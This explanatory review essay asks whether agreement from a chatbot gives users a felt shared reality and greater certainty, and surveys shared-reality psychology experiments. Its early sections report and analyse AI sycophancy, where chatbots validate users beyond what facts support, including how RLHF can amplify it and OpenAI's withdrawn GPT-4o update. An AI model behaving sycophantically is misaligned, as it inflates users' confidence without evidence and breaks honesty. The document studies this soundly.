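# Does agreement from a single AI system create a felt shared reality?

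## What the question asks

People often grow surer of an opinion when someone else seems to hold it too. Social psychologists study part of this effect as *shared reality*, the experience of having the same inner state (a belief, a feeling, a judgement) as someone else about some part of the world. They developed the idea by studying how people interact with each other. Many people now take their opinions to a chatbot, a program that uses a large language model to write replies, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. The question is whether agreement from one such system can produce the same experience and the same certainty.

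Nadia presents a plan at a meeting. Her colleague Tom, who usually has plenty to say, says nothing, and Nadia suspects that his silence was hostile. That evening she describes the meeting to a chatbot and asks whether she is reading too much into it. The chatbot replies that a talkative person's silence can be a way of undermining a colleague, and that her instinct is probably right.

Conversations of this kind are common. Cheng (2025) cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice, and notes that people who ask about personal situations often hope for an outside or unbiased view. Nadia hoped for one too. What she got is harder to describe, because it is easy to confuse four things: the AI's agreement, her feeling of company, her certainty, and whether she was right.

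The agreement is a property of the text, so anyone with the transcript can check whether the reply endorses Nadia's reading of Tom. A researcher can also calculate the share of sycophantic replies in thousands of transcripts (a sycophancy rate) without contacting any users.

The transcript does not show whether Nadia feels that another mind sees Tom's silence the same way she does. The same reply could make her feel that somebody finally understands, or she might equally regard it as the output of a machine that would have produced something pleasant whatever she typed.

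Her certainty is also separate. Suppose she was 60% sure that Tom was hostile before the conversation and 75% sure after it. The feeling of company could explain the rise, but she could also have become surer without that feeling, by treating the reply as evidence, as she would a thermometer reading. She could also feel thoroughly understood and be no surer than she was before.

Tom may have been hostile, or he may have had a migraine. The chatbot's agreement gives Nadia very little new evidence either way, because its only information about the meeting is her own account. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) makes the general point with a model of an ideal reasoner, one who revises beliefs strictly by the rules of probability. If a chatbot supplies examples that fit the reasoner's current guess, and the reasoner takes them for a fair sample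 of the world, the reasoner keeps growing more confident without getting closer to the truth. If Tom was in fact hostile, Nadia has become surer of something true, but for a poor reason.

### When agreement is sycophancy

Nothing in the story so far makes the chatbot's reply a bad one, and a friend with good judgement might have agreed with Nadia too. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the facts or merits support, so agreement that they do support isn't sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, describe it as inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) gives a similar definition, under which politeness, warmth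 and genuine agreement are harmless by themselves, but a reply without factual errors can still be sycophantic if the wish to affirm the user has displaced independent judgement.

"Wish" is a loose word here. In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters for gain, but most recent work drops the motive and treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, does the same. It sorts the pattern by whether its object is the user's position (a claim, an opinion) or the user as a person (abilities, character, emotions), and by whether it is explicit or works through framing, omission and tone. Nadia's evening could contain several of these at once. A reply that the meeting sounds upsetting validates her emotion, while a reply that Tom was undermining her endorses a claim about somebody else. As Yu and Rau (2026)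 note in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, people who share a problem may want both information and emotional validation, and one warm paragraph can comfort them while appearing to inform them.

Her case also shows why sycophancy is hard to establish. With a factual question, a researcher can check that the model answers correctly when nobody has hinted at a wrong answer, and then see whether it repeats a user's mistake. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic from genuine agreement in this way. For Tom's silence, there is no known correct answer to check against, but one can still test whether the replies change to match the user's view. Batista and Griffiths suggest asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?", and then asking whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to agree either way. If Nadia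 had written that she thought Tom was merely tired, and the chatbot had agreed just as readily, its agreement would have reflected her message and given her no information about Tom.

The usual explanation for sycophancy is how companies train these systems. People compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and scores each reply. The company then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the people comparing replies somewhat prefer ones that agree with them, the scores will reflect that preference.

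*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of the procedure just described, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here r is the reward and β measures how strongly training favours higher rewards. Suppose the original model was as likely to agree with Nadia as to question her, and agreeing replies earn a reward 0.2 higher. With β at 5, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the share of agreeing replies rises from 50% to 73%. The formula predicts almost no shift when the original model nearly always gives the same answer whatever the user believes, as it might with a well-learned fact. A model could either accept or question a user's reading of a colleague's silence,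 so there is plenty of room for a shift.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then running in ChatGPT, that the company released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

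It is less clear how much human raters are to blame. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public collections of human preferences and judge the preference for validation to be weak and concentrated in cases where agreement is often appropriate. They add that a model trained on such data could still learn to agree too broadly, because rewards for agreeing with true claims may simply teach it that agreement is rewarded.

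### Certainty, extremity and calibration

"Nadia's view got stronger" could mean at least three things.

*Certainty* and *confidence* here both mean how sure a person is that a view is right. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review by Derek Rucker and colleagues, describes certainty as a judgement about another judgement. Nadia judges that Tom's silence was hostile, then judges whether she is right about that. The review points out that certainty has no objective measure because it is a person's own assessment, so researchers have to ask. The question they ask matters a little, because Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, distinguish the sense that one's view is correct from the sense that one knows what one's view is. Nadia may be clear that she resents Tom's silence but unsure that she is right to. The sense of being correct is the one that bears on whether agreement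 turns a suspicion into a fact.

*Extremity* is how far a stated attitude lies from the middle of its scale. On a scale from −3 ("very hostile") through 0 ("neutral") to +3 ("very friendly"), a rating of −3 is more extreme than a rating of −1. Extremity differs from certainty, since someone can be absolutely sure that a remark was slightly rude.

*Calibration* is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person is 70% certain of each of many judgements, about 70% of them turn out to be true. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of judgements, and we can't work it out from Nadia's one belief about a particular Monday.

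Suppose she reads ten silences as hostile, and the truth about all ten later comes out. At first she rates each silence −1, is 60% sure of each reading, and is right about six. The table shows how her rating, confidence and accuracy can each change while the other two stay the same, and adds a case in which they do not change separately.

| | Rating of each silence | Certainty | Right, out of ten | Gap between certainty and accuracy |
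|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −1 | 60% | 6 | none |
| Only extremity changes | −3 | 60% | 6 | none |
| Only certainty changes | −1 | 80% | 8 | none |
| Only calibration changes | −1 | 60% | 3 | 30 points |
| Certainty rises, accuracy does not | −1 | 80% | 6 | 20 points |

Certainty can rise without harming calibration only if accuracy rises too, as it would if Nadia got better at reading people and knew it. Her calibration can also fail without any change in her, if she moves to a team whose members go quiet when they concentrate and reads them as she read the old one. The bottom row shows the concern with an agreeable chatbot, which is that Nadia becomes surer than her record justifies while her ratings stay the same and she makes no more mistakes than before. An experiment that recorded only her opinions, or only her errors, would miss this.

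### Reading the experiments

Suppose people chat with an agreeable chatbot about a grievance and end up ten points more certain about it. Some of that rise might have come from thinking about the grievance for ten minutes or putting it into words. To find out, researchers add a *control condition*, a group that goes through the same procedure without the factor under study. They assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups differ on average only in what the researchers did to them. They then attribute the difference in results to that factor.

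The meaning of that difference depends on the control group. If the control chatbot argues back, a gap in certainty might arise because agreement raised certainty, because argument lowered it, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by comparing an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one that offers several perspectives and takes no side. Two of its studies add a challenging chatbot. All versions have the same instructions about tone, formatting and conversational style, which guards against mistaking the effect of a friendly manner for the effect of agreement. An experiment without a neutral group may still show that agreeing and arguing chatbots have different effects, but it cannot show how much of the difference is due to agreement.

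Experiments also measure certainty on different scales, some from 1 to 9 and others from 0 to 100. Expressing the difference between groups in standard deviations, as an *effect size*, makes their results easier to compare. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the agreeing group averages 6.75 on a nine-point scale, the control group averages 6.0, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.5, the effect size is 0.75 divided by 1.5, or 0.5. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average person in the agreeing group is then surer than about 69% of the control group. At an effect size of 0.2, the figure is about 58%, a difference that would be hard to notice in any one person. Comparisons between studies still need caution, because the same 0.75-point difference gives a larger effect size when the people sampled resemble each other and their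 scores spread less.

The last term is *mediation*. A mediator is a step in between, through which a cause has its effect. The proposal here is that agreement produces a felt shared reality, which then raises certainty. To test it, researchers measure both the feeling and the certainty. Suppose agreement raises certainty by 10 points in total. It also raises the feeling of sharing a view by 1 point on a questionnaire, and among people in the same condition, each extra point of that feeling goes with 4 more points of certainty. The path through the feeling then accounts for 1 × 4 = 4 of the 10 points. The other 6 come by some other route, such as Nadia treating the reply as evidence, the way she would a thermometer reading.

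Mediation results deserve less trust than the experiments around them because researchers can assign agreement at random but usually only measure the feeling of shared reality. People who feel that the chatbot shares their view may also differ from others in how much they like chatbots or how sure they were to begin with. Causation could also run the other way, since becoming convinced that Tom was hostile might make someone feel that any sensible partner must see it too.

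### Three questions in order

*What does a felt shared reality require?* The answer determines whether Nadia's chatbot could create one at all. If the partner must actually have a view of Tom, then whether a chatbot qualifies depends largely on what language models are. If Nadia only has to believe that the partner has a view, the question is psychological, and researchers can study it with a questionnaire. Her trust in the partner's judgement and her reasons for talking to it may also matter.

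*What does one agreeing partner do, compared with several?* Nadia hears from only one partner in the chat window. If three colleagues had separately remarked to her on Tom's behaviour after the meeting, she would have had better grounds for her suspicion, and perhaps a stronger sense that it was simply a fact. If one human partner adds little certainty, a chatbot that matched a human partner would also add little, and the worry about agreeable AI would need another basis, such as how often people consult it.

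*Does an AI system have the same effect?* A chatbot could raise a person's certainty as much as a friend does without creating a sense of a shared view. It could also make people feel thoroughly understood without making them any surer. Experiments therefore need to measure both certainty and the feeling of a shared view. A rise in certainty alone could mean that people treated the chatbot as a source of information, as they would a thermometer, and the feeling alone would not show that anybody's beliefs had changed.

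## What counts as a shared reality

How psychologists define a shared reality determines whether Nadia's partner must actually have a view of Tom. Their definition grew out of an older idea about why people want others to agree with them.

*Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) traces that idea to the social psychologist Leon Festinger, who argued in 1950 that people experience an opinion as valid when others who are similar enough to them share it. They need this agreement most when they cannot check the facts themselves. For example, a person can find out whether a door is locked by trying it, but has no such test for what a colleague's silence means. Festinger wrote that an opinion of that sort is valid when it is "anchored in a group of people" who think alike. This group need only include the people one looks to on such matters.

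Muzafer Sherif produced an early example of shared reality in 1936, using a fixed point of light that seems to wander in a completely dark room. When people estimated its movement together, their estimates soon converged on a figure that came from the group, since the light never moved. Different groups settled on different figures, and members kept to their group's figure when they later judged in private.

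In 1996 Curtis Hardin and Tory Higgins built such findings into a general account of shared reality. They argued that *social verification*, meaning another person's agreement or confirmation, makes a private view feel like a fact, and they compared this to how scientists check a measurement. Agreement makes a view seem reliable, because one expects other people to hold it again tomorrow, and valid, because it appears to reflect something in the world and not just in one's own head.

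### Four conditions

Later experimenters mostly use the definition of a shared reality that Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine set out in *Shared Reality* (2009). It has four conditions: a person feels that she has something in common with someone else, what they have in common is an inner state, that state is about something, and suitable motives led her to feel this.

Two people have a shared reality only if they have an inner state in common, so matching behaviour is not enough. Two people may both clap after a candidate's speech, but neither has a shared reality with the other until she takes the other's clapping as a sign of liking the candidate. Copying can even hinder a shared reality. Echterhoff and colleagues imagine a teenage boy who spends an evening mimicking his sister's every movement, including her nodding along to her favourite song. She feels mocked, and she learns nothing about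 his taste in music from his nodding, since he would have copied any other movement just as readily.

The inner state must also be about something, such as a person, a film or an election. Psychologists call this the *target*. If Nadia and a friend are both gloomy one evening, they have no shared reality unless they are gloomy about the same thing.

A shared reality also depends on people's motives, which is the most debatable part of the definition. *Epistemic* motives are wishes to understand what something is like, and *relational* motives are wishes to feel connected to someone. Suppose a new employee talks a great deal, and her colleagues wonder whether she is sociable or boastful. By settling on one reading together, they become surer of it and feel closer to each other. An employee who adopts the manager's view of the newcomer only to win a promotion also ends up with the manager's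 opinion, but Echterhoff and colleagues do not count that as a shared reality. They compare this to democracy, where people care how a consensus came about as well as what it is. They add that a shared reality is always about a target, so it always serves the wish to understand to some extent and never only the wish to connect.

One could object that this builds a cause into the definition of its effect. The ambitious employee might sincerely come to feel that she and the manager see the newcomer alike, and it seems odd to refuse to call that feeling a shared reality because of how it began. Echterhoff and colleagues would say that nobody can prove a definition correct and that it should be judged by its usefulness. The experiments below are relevant because they test whether people's motives change how a common view affects them.

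Finally, the person must experience the match. A newcomer to a research laboratory thinks the established members are arrogant and wants an ally. At a meeting she sees a second newcomer looking tense and concludes that this woman finds them arrogant too. The first newcomer now has a shared reality with the second, although she is mistaken. The second newcomer idolizes the established members as academics, and she is always uncomfortable around people she admires. When she explains this, the first newcomer's shared reality ends.

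So the commonality can be an illusion and still count. The partner may hold a different view, or be thinking about something else, as long as the person believes otherwise. This mistake is easy to make because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Real similarity may do little if nobody feels it. Echterhoff and colleagues cite 2006 experiments in which Elizabeth Pinel and others found that people liked a partner more when they sensed that the two of them shared inner states. An objective similarity, such as coming from the same town, increased liking only if that sense was also strong.

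This definition requires Nadia to believe that her partner has a view of Tom, but the partner doesn't need to have one. Whether people believe this about a chatbot is a separate question.

### Agreement, empathy and being heard

A shared reality requires more than agreement, though the two are easily confused. Two strangers who never meet can hold the same opinion of someone without any sense of sharing it. Knowing another person's opinion is not enough either. Someone can know that Thomas believes the new colleague is nice without taking a view on whether she is. To have a shared reality with Thomas about her, they must also take it as true that she is nice.

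In empathy, people can have the same feeling about different things. For example, a man may be sad because his wife has left him, while his friend is sad to see him in pain. They would have a shared reality if the friend were also sad that the wife had left.

*Common ground* is the background knowledge that people in a conversation take for granted. A scientist and a politician may both know that "IRB" stands for institutional review board, a committee that oversees the ethics of research. They can discuss IRBs without confusion even if the scientist finds them obstructive and the politician approves of them.

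Feeling listened to is harder to separate from shared reality, because a good listener often seems to agree. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021), in a review also called *Shared Reality*, describe a study in which pairs of strangers discussed ambiguous images in an online chat. Participants who reported a stronger sense of sharing thoughts and feelings with their partner were also more certain what the images showed. The link remained after the researchers controlled for how similar the partner seemed and how much participants felt listened to and valued. This supports treating feeling listened to and feeling a shared reality as distinct. But the researchers only measured these feelings, so certainty may have produced the sense of sharing rather than the reverse.

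### The saying-is-believing experiment

Much of the evidence about shared reality comes from an indirect sign of it in people's memories. Higgins and W. S. Rholes devised the basic experiment in 1978, and researchers still use it in much the same form:

1. The experimenter tells a participant about another volunteer, the listener, who knows a man called Michael. The experimenter mentions in passing that the listener likes Michael. Other participants hear that the listener dislikes him.
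2. The participant reads a short essay about Michael, in which each passage allows a kind and an unkind reading. In one of them, once Michael decides to do something "it is as good as done", however long or difficult the job, and he seldom changes his mind even when he would do better to. He could be persistent or stubborn.
3. The participant describes Michael to the listener without naming him. The listener supposedly has to work out which of several people the description fits.
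4. After a delay, which has ranged from about ten minutes to several weeks, the participant tries to write out the original essay as accurately as possible.

Participants tend to call Michael persistent if the listener likes him and stubborn if the listener does not. Their memory of the essay then shifts in the same direction. Psychologists call this the *saying-is-believing effect* and the shift in memory a *recall bias*. To measure it, two coders rate both the description and the recalled essay from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive), without knowing what the participant heard about the listener.

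Researchers could ask participants what they think of Michael, but people may correct an opinion they suspect is biased. In the memory test, participants are trying to reproduce a text, so it is less obvious to them that the researchers are interested in how favourable it is to Michael.

In most of these experiments, the experimenter made up the listener. If the recall bias does reflect a shared reality, people can have one with someone who does not exist, which is a clear case of illusory commonality.

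As Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll point out, their participants have not yet formed an impression of Michael when they learn what the listener thinks. Nadia, by contrast, already had a suspicion and wanted to check it. The participants also adjust to the listener, whereas an agreeable chatbot is the one adjusting to its user. The experiments are therefore a better guide to when people take a partner's view as real than to how far agreement strengthens a view they already hold.

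### Tailoring without believing

If the recall bias came simply from describing Michael in slanted words, it should appear whenever people slant their words. Often it does not.

In their first experiment, Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll had 65 students at the University of Cologne describe Michael, a man in an essay, to a listener called Armin. Ten minutes later the experimenter told half of them that Armin had identified Michael from their description, and the other half that he had failed. Among students told that Armin had succeeded, those whose listener liked Michael recalled the essay more positively (0.84 on average) than those whose listener disliked him (−0.63), an effect size of 1.23. Among those told he had failed, the averages were 0.16 and 0.00, a difference that could easily be chance. The students had finished their descriptions before they heard the result, so it cannot have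 changed what they wrote, but it may have changed whether they felt that they and Armin had the same man in mind.

The second experiment varied who Armin was. Of 66 students, some wrote to a fellow student and others to a trainee hairdresser, whom the researchers chose as a member of an out-group, a group the students did not feel part of. Both sets of students tailored their descriptions. Among those writing to the fellow student, later recall of the essay scored 0.91 or −0.82, depending on Armin's attitude. With the hairdresser, the scores were 0.75 and 0.29, and the gap was no longer statistically reliable. In 2008 Echterhoff, Higgins and others found the same pattern when German students wrote to a Turkish listener. Those students more often reported actively trying to suit the listener, which fits with politeness as their motive.

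The 2008 experiments also tested motives directly. Some participants described Michael under the usual instructions, some could earn money by tailoring their description to the listener's attitude, and some had to exaggerate for entertainment. The table gives the average ratings that Higgins and colleagues report.

| Reason for tailoring | Description, if the listener likes / dislikes Michael | Gap | Recall, if the listener likes / dislikes Michael | Gap |
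|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual task | 1.60 / −0.50 | 2.10 | 1.06 / 0.13 | 0.93 |
| Payment | 2.60 / −1.60 | 4.20 | 0.29 / 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Entertainment | 3.80 / −4.60 | 8.40 | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.02 |

Participants who exaggerated for entertainment slanted their descriptions four times as much as those doing the usual task, yet the listener's attitude barely affected their memories. Those who wrote for money showed the same pattern less strongly. This is the best evidence for including motives in the definition of shared reality, because all three groups wrote descriptions that suited the listener, but only the group doing the usual task came to remember Michael that way.

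Explicitly telling people to tailor their descriptions has a similar effect. Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues (2010), in *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory*, instructed some of their 156 students to describe Michael in line with the listener's attitude. These students tailored more than the rest but showed no recall bias, while the others showed one with an effect size of 0.95. Whether students learned the listener's attitude before or after reading the essay made no reliable difference. That brings the experiment a little closer to ordinary life, where people usually witness something first and talk about it later.

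Kopietz and colleagues also asked how clear and unambiguous the students' view of Michael was. On a seven-point scale, those under the usual instructions averaged 5.23 and those under orders 4.78. The effect size was only 0.27, and the difference was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Everyone in the comparison had a listener, so the result does not show that either group was more certain than people without one.

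An explicit instruction has not always produced this result. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll cite a 2002 study by Alexander Todorov in which such an instruction removed the bias from people's impressions of the target but not from their memories.

### The role of trust

Psychologists in this field explain most of these results by *epistemic trust*, the willingness to treat a partner's view of the target as a guide to what is true. In the hairdresser experiment, Echterhoff and colleagues asked students whether one could trust Armin's judgement of other people. The fellow student got higher ratings, and students who trusted Armin more showed a larger recall bias. Differences in trust seemed to account for part of the gap in recall bias between the two listeners, although the formal test of this fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.09). Echterhoff and colleagues report firmer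 support from a pooled analysis of the 2008 experiments, in which trust accounted for a significant part of the effect of people's goals on their recall.

However, this kind of trust is weak evidence for a *shared* reality, because people also trust instruments such as thermometers. If the students relied on Armin only because he knew Michael, the recall bias would show that they had taken on Armin's information, but not that they shared a view with him.

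A 2009 study by Echterhoff, Lang, Krämer and Higgins is evidence against that reading. They had students describe an employee either to a student temp or to a company board member, who had far more expertise in assessing staff. Students tailored their descriptions to both, but only those writing to the temp showed a recall bias. If people were simply looking for the best-informed source, the board member should have had more influence. The students also trusted the temp more, but the trust measure combined confidence in the person's judgement with readiness to be close to him or her, so it cannot show which mattered more.

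A listener's knowledge does matter in other circumstances. *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication* (Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, 2017) found that German students showed the recall bias with a Turkish listener if the target was also Turkish, which gave the listener some claim to know better. Three Turkish listeners who agreed with each other had a similar effect. *Adjusting shared reality*, by the same researchers, found no bias with an out-group listener when the experimenter merely reported that the listener had identified the target. Together, the studies suggest that people want a partner who is both believable and in some sense one of their own, and that extra authority can make up for the partner being an outsider.

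### Rival explanations

Higgins and Rholes first explained the effect in 1978 without referring to sharing. They proposed that a person who calls Michael stubborn remembers both that description and the essay, but the memory of the essay fades faster, so the person relies more on the description over time. Another version of this explanation is that people rehearse the parts of the essay that suit the listener and so remember those parts better.

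The failure-feedback experiment is the main difficulty for both accounts. The students who heard that Armin had failed had written and rehearsed the same sort of description as everyone else, yet they showed no bias. Echterhoff and colleagues also checked whether people who tailored their descriptions for money, amusement or obedience simply remembered the essay better. They did not. If anything, they reproduced fewer of its details accurately, and they were no better at telling which statements came from the essay and which from their own description.

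Memory processes may still contribute. Wagner and Echterhoff argued in a 2024 conference talk that cognitive processes and people's motives often produce biases of this kind together. For instance, a wish to agree with the listener might make the details that suit the listener come to mind more easily. On this view, the mechanism that Higgins and Rholes had in mind still plays a role, but it depends on the person's reasons for communicating.

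*Cognitive dissonance* is a more serious rival explanation. In this theory, also Festinger's, people feel discomfort when their actions clash with their beliefs, and they may change the beliefs to relieve it. A participant who has just written a slanted description can still consider herself honest if she remembers the essay as matching it. The theory also explains why payment and blatant instructions remove the bias, since a participant who can attribute the slant to either has no discomfort to relieve.

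Echterhoff and colleagues reply that failure feedback should increase the discomfort, because the slanted description achieved nothing, yet the recall bias disappears. They argue that people should also feel more discomfort after adapting to an out-group listener. This argument is weaker than it looks, because they explain that adaptation as politeness, which is an excuse much like payment. Their other evidence is stronger. In three experiments, how much people felt that outside demands had shaped their description was almost unrelated to the size of their recall bias. If dissonance caused the bias, people who had such an excuse should have shown less of it. Dissonance theory also implies that people who trust the listener have less to feel uncomfortable about and so should adjust their memory less, but they adjust it more.

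### Replications and awkward results

Almost all the experiments described so far come from a network of researchers around Higgins and Echterhoff, and some of the network's own results fit the theory badly.

In a second experiment, Kopietz and colleagues gave 74 students invented feedback on their ability to judge people. Those told they were poor judges tailored their descriptions to the listener, as expected of people with a strong need for certainty. Those told they were good judges did not tailor their descriptions, but their recall was still biased towards the listener's attitude. Kopietz and colleagues suggest that these students may have treated the attitude as extra information about Michael. If so, a recall bias does not always indicate a shared reality, and experimenters need other evidence of what caused it.

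Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022), in *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, had 151 students at Columbia University describe a target to two listeners, one who liked him and one who disliked him. The experimenters then told the students that only one listener had identified him. Students' recall leaned towards that listener's view, averaging 0.66 when the listener liked the target and −0.01 when the listener disliked him. The difference is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, about a third of the effect in Cologne, although writing two opposed descriptions may have weakened it. Unlike in earlier studies, how slanted the descriptions were did not explain the bias. When 109 of the students repeated the memory test a week later, the bias had gone, whereas Higgins and Rholes had still found it after two weeks.

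Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect*, report a test from outside the network, though they thank Wagner and Echterhoff for help with the materials and the choice of topic. Their 70 participants, from a university in Tianjin, each described one person by typing online and another face to face, to a listener who was really the experimenters' assistant. Both the tailoring and the recall bias appeared. The listener's attitude accounted for 89% of the variation between participants in how positive their recall was, compared with about 27% for an effect of the size found in Cologne. The effect is so strong that the study needs repeating before anyone relies on its size.

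The Tianjin study confirms that the basic pattern extends beyond German and American students. It does not test the explanation, because Yin and Liu told every participant that the listener had succeeded and gave nobody a competing motive such as payment. Participants also filled in questionnaires on how far they felt a shared reality with the listener, but their answers did not explain why recall differed between the online and face-to-face conversations. The analysis did not address whether the feeling explains the recall bias itself.

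## How researchers tell that a shared reality is felt

The recall bias is an awkward way to detect a feeling. Measuring it requires an unfamiliar target and trained coders, and even then the bias may have another cause, as Kopietz and colleagues suspected. The procedure would not work for Nadia because she was at the meeting herself, so there is no original text to compare with her memory of Tom.

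Researchers have two questionnaires for asking people whether they feel a shared reality. SR-T, from *The role of target-specific shared reality in interpersonal interactions* (Rossignac-Milon, Schmalbach and colleagues, 2024), measures how far someone feels they share a partner's view of one particular target. SR-G, from *Merged Minds* (Rossignac-Milon, Bolger and colleagues, 2021), measures how far they feel they share a view of the world in general. *Merged Minds* also includes a scheme for rating conversations, in which observers look for signs that two people are thinking alike.

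| Instrument | Who provides the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SR-T | The participant, in five ratings from 1 to 7 | "I feel the same way about the candidates as Michael does" |
| SR-G | The participant, in eight ratings from 1 to 7 | "We often anticipated what the other was about to say" |
| Conversational signs | Three observers, who each give the pair four ratings from 1 to 7 | One partner writes "That's exactly what I was thinking!" |
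| Recall bias | Two coders, who rate what the participant remembers from −5 to +5 | After writing to someone who likes Michael, the participant recalls him as persistent, not stubborn |

### Twenty ratings from an invented partner

Schmalbach, Hennemuth and Echterhoff (2019), in *A Tool for Assessing the Experience of Shared Reality*, tested a German version of SR-T. In their first study, 218 people each worked online with a supposed fellow participant whom the researchers had invented.

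1. The participant looked at a picture of an ambiguous social scene and rated four statements about it, such as "The man with the ball feels alone", from 1 to 6.
2. The participant then saw the partner's ratings, which the researchers had set either close to the participant's own or far from them.
3. After five pictures, the participant filled in a preliminary SR-T with four items, along with questions about the partner.

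The researchers also varied the partner's name. Some participants worked with "Michael" and others with "Khaled", a name meant to suggest someone from the Middle East, and so an out-group member. The table gives the average scores on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Michael, close ratings | Khaled, close ratings | Michael, distant ratings | Khaled, distant ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-T | 4.74 | 4.68 | 1.55 | 1.66 |
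| Trust in the partner's judgement | 4.79 | 4.63 | 2.45 | 2.47 |
| Wish to get on with the partner | 3.96 | 4.28 | 3.17 | 3.47 |

Agreement raised SR-T scores by 3.45 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person with an agreeing partner would score higher than 99.9% of those with a disagreeing one. The partner's name made no detectable difference to SR-T.

The difference is this large partly because one group saw a partner agree with them on some twenty statements while the other saw a partner disagree on as many, with no neutral group in between. Two studies in the 2024 paper did include a middle group. Participants chose between two equally qualified job candidates four times, and learned that a partner had made the same choice every time, twice or never. In the first study, SR-T averaged 5.74, 4.13 and 2.45, respectively. Compared with the middle group, agreement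 raised the score about as much as disagreement lowered it.

Those figures are also suspiciously regular. Each additional agreement added about 0.8 points, so participants may simply have been reporting how often the partner had agreed with them.

### Sharing a view or noticing a match

The result for Khaled is hard to reconcile with the memory experiments, in which German students showed little or no recall bias with a Turkish listener or a trainee hairdresser. If people do not readily share a reality with an outsider, SR-T should have been lower for Khaled.

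Perhaps SR-T registers a match between two sets of ratings, whoever supplies them, while memory changes only when people accept the other person's view. But these participants may not have seen Khaled as much of an outsider. Schmalbach and colleagues note that the sample was fairly young, educated and presumably left-leaning, and participants trusted Khaled's judgement about as much as Michael's. Distrust may be what prevents a shared reality with out-group listeners, and there was little of it here.

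Another difference is that Khaled confirmed what participants had already said, whereas the Turkish listener held an opinion that they could adopt. People may welcome agreement from someone whose opinion they would not adopt. The picture study had no memory test, so it cannot show which of these explanations is right.

Participants knew almost nothing about the partner except a name and some ratings, yet those who saw ratings close to their own trusted the partner's judgement over two points more. They apparently took agreement with themselves as a sign of good judgement. This suggests that trust can be a result of agreement as well as a condition for it.

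Schmalbach and colleagues first checked whether SR-T merely repeats what other questionnaires measure. The partner's agreement accounted for about 75% of the variation in SR-T scores, and still accounted for 43% after they controlled for how close participants felt to the partner, how much they liked and trusted the partner, and their own mood and self-esteem. So SR-T measures more than liking or closeness. However, none of these controls measured whether participants noticed that the partner's ratings resembled their own, which could explain the 43% that remained.

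The other evidence comes from a second study, on memory, in which 112 people described Michael to a listener called Jan in the usual way. Those with higher SR-T scores tended to show a larger recall bias (a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). SR-T scores were almost unrelated to how far people had slanted their descriptions (0.11), so they did not just reflect having said agreeable things to Jan.

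In a third study, 192 people only read another person's favourable thoughts about Michael and wrote no description. The correlation between SR-T and recall was weaker, at 0.16. Schmalbach and colleagues conclude that a recall bias need not always depend on a sense of sharing. The weaker correlation also fits a 1978 result that Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll cite, in which the saying-is-believing effect disappeared among people who expected to write a description but never did.

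Rossignac-Milon and colleagues (2024) found a stronger correlation (0.51) among American undergraduates. The listener's attitude strongly affected what students with high SR-T scores remembered, but had no reliable effect for students with low scores.

These correlations are the best evidence that SR-T measures more than a count of agreements, since participants in the memory experiments received no count to report. But they do not show that a feeling of sharing changed anyone's memory. In all three studies, people filled in SR-T after the memory test. Suppose a student comes to like Michael for some unrelated reason. She will probably remember him favorably, and if the listener likes him too, she will truthfully report that they agree. SR-T and the recall bias would then be correlated even if the sense of sharing had no influence on memory.

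The same problem affects the paper's survey of 475 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Friends' and family's attitudes to precautions such as masks predicted respondents' own behaviour much better when SR-T was high. We would expect this if SR-T measured plain agreement, because someone who says that her friends favour masks, and that she sees masks as they do, has already said that she favours masks.

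An experiment could test whether people answering the SR-T are reporting a view they feel they share with their partner or only counting matches. Researchers could show everyone the same matching ratings but tell some participants that the partner had clicked at random. Participants who only count matches would score just as high after being told this, but those who report a shared view would score lower, because random clicks don't express a view.

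For now, SR-T is best read as a measure of whether people believe they and a partner see something the same way. This covers most of Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine's definition of a shared reality, because the items cover an inner state, a specific target and the person's own experience. The items leave out motives, which the recall bias does depend on, so the two instruments cover different parts of the definition.

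### Seeing the world alike

Two old friends who see most things the same way but disagree about one politician would have a high SR-G and a low SR-T for that politician. *Merged Minds* introduced SR-G because people in conversation rarely keep to one topic, and they often come away with an impression of whether the other person thinks as they do. The SR-G measure for a single conversation includes the items "we saw the world in the same way" and "we thought of things at the exact same time".

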